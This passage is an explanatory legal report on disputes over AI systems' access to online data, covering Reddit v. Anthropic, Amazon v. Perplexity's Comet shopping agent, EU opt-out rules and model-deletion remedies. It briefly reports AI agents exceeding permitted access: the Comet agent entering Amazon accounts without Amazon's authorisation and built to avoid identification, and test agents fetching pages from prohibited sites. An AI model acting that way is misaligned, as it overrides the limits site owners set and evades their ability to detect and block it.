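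Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. The Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that protect rights equivalent to copyright, so Anthropic could get such claims dismissed. To avoid this, each of Reddit's claims needs an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. Fair use, the defence that has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, applies to copyright claims but not to claims for breach of contract.

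In an order of 28 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson found that all five of Reddit's claims against Anthropic included an element that copyright does not cover, and she returned the case to state court. For instance, the contract restricts methods of access and protects Reddit's servers from strain. For the unfair competition claim, she relied partly on Anthropic's public statements. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), Reddit alleges that Anthropic told the public it honoured robots.txt while ignoring the file on Reddit, which could be a fraudulent business practice.

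If that theory succeeds, a company that promises to follow a voluntary signal could become legally bound by it. The same reasoning might apply to the four companies that have announced support for the shared training token. It would not apply to a company that has made no promise, which gives cautious companies a reason to avoid making one.

Thompson's order decided only which court should hear the case. She wrote that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but she was relying on Reddit's complaint, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". Anthropic then repeated the copyright argument in the state court, where Judge Harold Kahn heard the two sides for nearly two hours on 12 August, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic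 clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) reports that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's point that Anthropic had violated obligations about users' privacy, but gave no sign of how he would rule.

Other judges have rejected similar claims. The New York court in the SerpApi case dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims because they were in substance copyright claims, and Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim on the same ground. A contract also binds only those who have agreed to it, and a developer that buys Reddit posts from a scraping company may never have visited Reddit.

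### Amazon and the shopping agent

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity refused to have the agent identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent law.

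The district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. It reasoned that the agent needed Amazon's authorisation even with the customer's permission, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court's preliminary injunction, a temporary order until the case is decided, barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way and certify that it had done so, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. By early April, the court had suspended the order during the appeal, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

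The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the injunction on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports the judges' reasoning that the CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, using the customer's own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users of such agents into criminals.

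Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court.

The judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and on the facts before them. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in some other way, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept. Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at how much an agent's provider does for its users. Past some point, which nobody has defined, the provider would count as the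 one acting instead of the user.

For now, a condition against AI agents is easier to enforce against the customer than against the company that built the agent. Amazon could close the accounts of people who shop with Comet, but few retailers want to punish their buyers, and Amazon would first have to identify them. Treating the agent as merely the user's tool also creates a problem in cases like the experiments on scraping agents, where agents fetched pages from prohibited sites under prompts that only named the site. The user may be held responsible for breaking a rule that only the agent had a chance to read.

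### The European reservation

The European Union's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 4(3) removes this permission where the owner has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for works that are publicly available online. A commercial developer that copies a picture despite a valid reservation infringes copyright unless it has a licence or another exception applies.

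The default still favours the developer, because rights are reserved only if the owner says so. Article 3 contains a separate permission, which owners cannot opt out of, for scientific research by research organisations, such as universities, and by cultural heritage institutions.

Both permissions came up in a lawsuit by Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, against LAION, the non-profit behind the image dataset LAION-5B. In 2021, LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website to check that the caption matched the picture. The agency's terms forbade automated programs on the site. Kneschke argued that the download infringed copyright.

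The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It classed LAION's work as scientific research, so the agency's refusal had no effect. The judges remarked in passing that a refusal in ordinary language might well be "machine-readable", since modern AI can understand it. The Hamburg appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 but took a stricter view of the refusal. It held that LAION could also rely on the general permission, because Kneschke had not shown that software available in 2021 could read and act on the agency's terms. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

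The appeal court's test depends on when the copying took place, so the answer could be different for a picture downloaded today. But in Imperial and colleagues' experiments, even the better agents acted reliably on a site's terms only when the researchers pasted them in. An owner is therefore safer using a standard format as well as plain words.

Robots.txt can also fail to reserve an owner's rights. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled in a case involving publishers that had barred several AI crawlers by name, including GPTBot. It held that they had not shown a valid reservation against a media monitoring company whose crawler was not on the list. An owner who forgets to list a crawler may therefore have given its operator permission.

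### Which formats count

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The code of practice of July 2025 describes what such a policy should contain. Its signatories promise that crawlers gathering training data, whether run by them or on their behalf, will read and follow robots.txt. They also promise to respect other suitable machine-readable formats and not to bypass technical barriers. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

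Signing is voluntary, but the duty in the AI Act is mandatory. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that neglect it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a large developer, this is a far greater threat than a lawsuit by one photographer. But the promise about robots.txt covers crawling for training, so it does not determine what a page fetcher must do when it retrieves a page to answer a user's question.

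Because of the phrase "other suitable formats", owners cannot tell which of the competing signals will be binding. In December 2025, the Commission opened a consultation to draw up a list of generally agreed opt-out formats, which it plans to review at least every two years. Such a list would give owners a safe choice, and developers could no longer use the excuse that they did not recognise a signal. It could also exclude owners who cannot use the listed formats, such as the flood photographer if the list favoured signals tied to a website.

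### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two web browser signals show how much difference a law can make. Each is one short line in the request for a page, indicating that the visitor objects to certain uses of personal data.

Privacy researchers proposed Do Not Track, a browser signal, in 2009. By 2012 the major browsers had adopted it or promised to, but no American law required websites to obey it. Advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates argued for years about what "tracking" meant. When Microsoft switched the signal on by default in 2012, advertisers objected that it no longer expressed the user's choice. California passed a law in 2013 that made websites disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal. The World Wide Web Consortium, which had been writing the standard, closed its working group in January 2019. Apple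 removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because trackers could use the signal to help recognise a browser.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is a browser signal that asks websites not to sell or share the user's personal data. California's privacy law gives residents the right to stop a business from doing either, and the regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a valid request. In August 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. In September 2025, the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million for violations that included the same failure. Another California law requires browsers to offer a signal of this kind from January 2027.

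Compliance is still incomplete. In a study published in April 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, visited 40 online retailers with the signal switched on and then looked for targeted advertisements from the same retailers elsewhere on the web. Twelve of the 40 (30%) appeared to have ignored the request. The other 28 did not necessarily comply, since a retailer could have sold the data without an advertisement appearing during the test. Forty retailers are also too few to represent the web.

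The law added a fixed meaning for the signal, a duty to obey it and a regulator that can impose penalties without waiting for an injured customer to sue. Anyone, including the regulator, can easily check compliance by switching the signal on, opening a shop's website and watching which advertising companies the page contacts, because the visitor's browser sends those requests. A refusal of AI training has a legal meaning in Europe and may soon have a list of approved formats, but no comparable test shows whether a developer has obeyed it, so a regulator would have to inspect the developer's records.

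### Orders to delete models

Data may already have shaped a model by the time its owner wins a case, so the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photographs and the face-recognition models it had developed from users' photographs. In 2022, the FTC imposed a similar order on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

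These orders require deleting the whole model, which avoids the technical problem of removing one person's influence from it. That was proportionate when a company had built a specialised product largely from data it should not have used. But a large language model has learned from millions of sources, and destroying it over one newspaper's archive would cost the developer vastly more than the archive is worth. The New York Times asked for the destruction of models in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, but such a large request may be more useful as leverage in negotiations than likely to be granted.

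Remedies in disputes with AI companies have more often required the companies to destroy data but not models. The Amazon injunction would have required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors required it to pay $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of the books, but not its models.

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court concluded that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, that this amounted to copying, and that the permission for text and data mining did not cover it. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them in its answers, but the ruling was open to appeal. GEMA could prove its case because the songs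 were famous enough for the models to have memorised them. A photographer or journalist whose work had only slightly influenced a model would have no comparable evidence.
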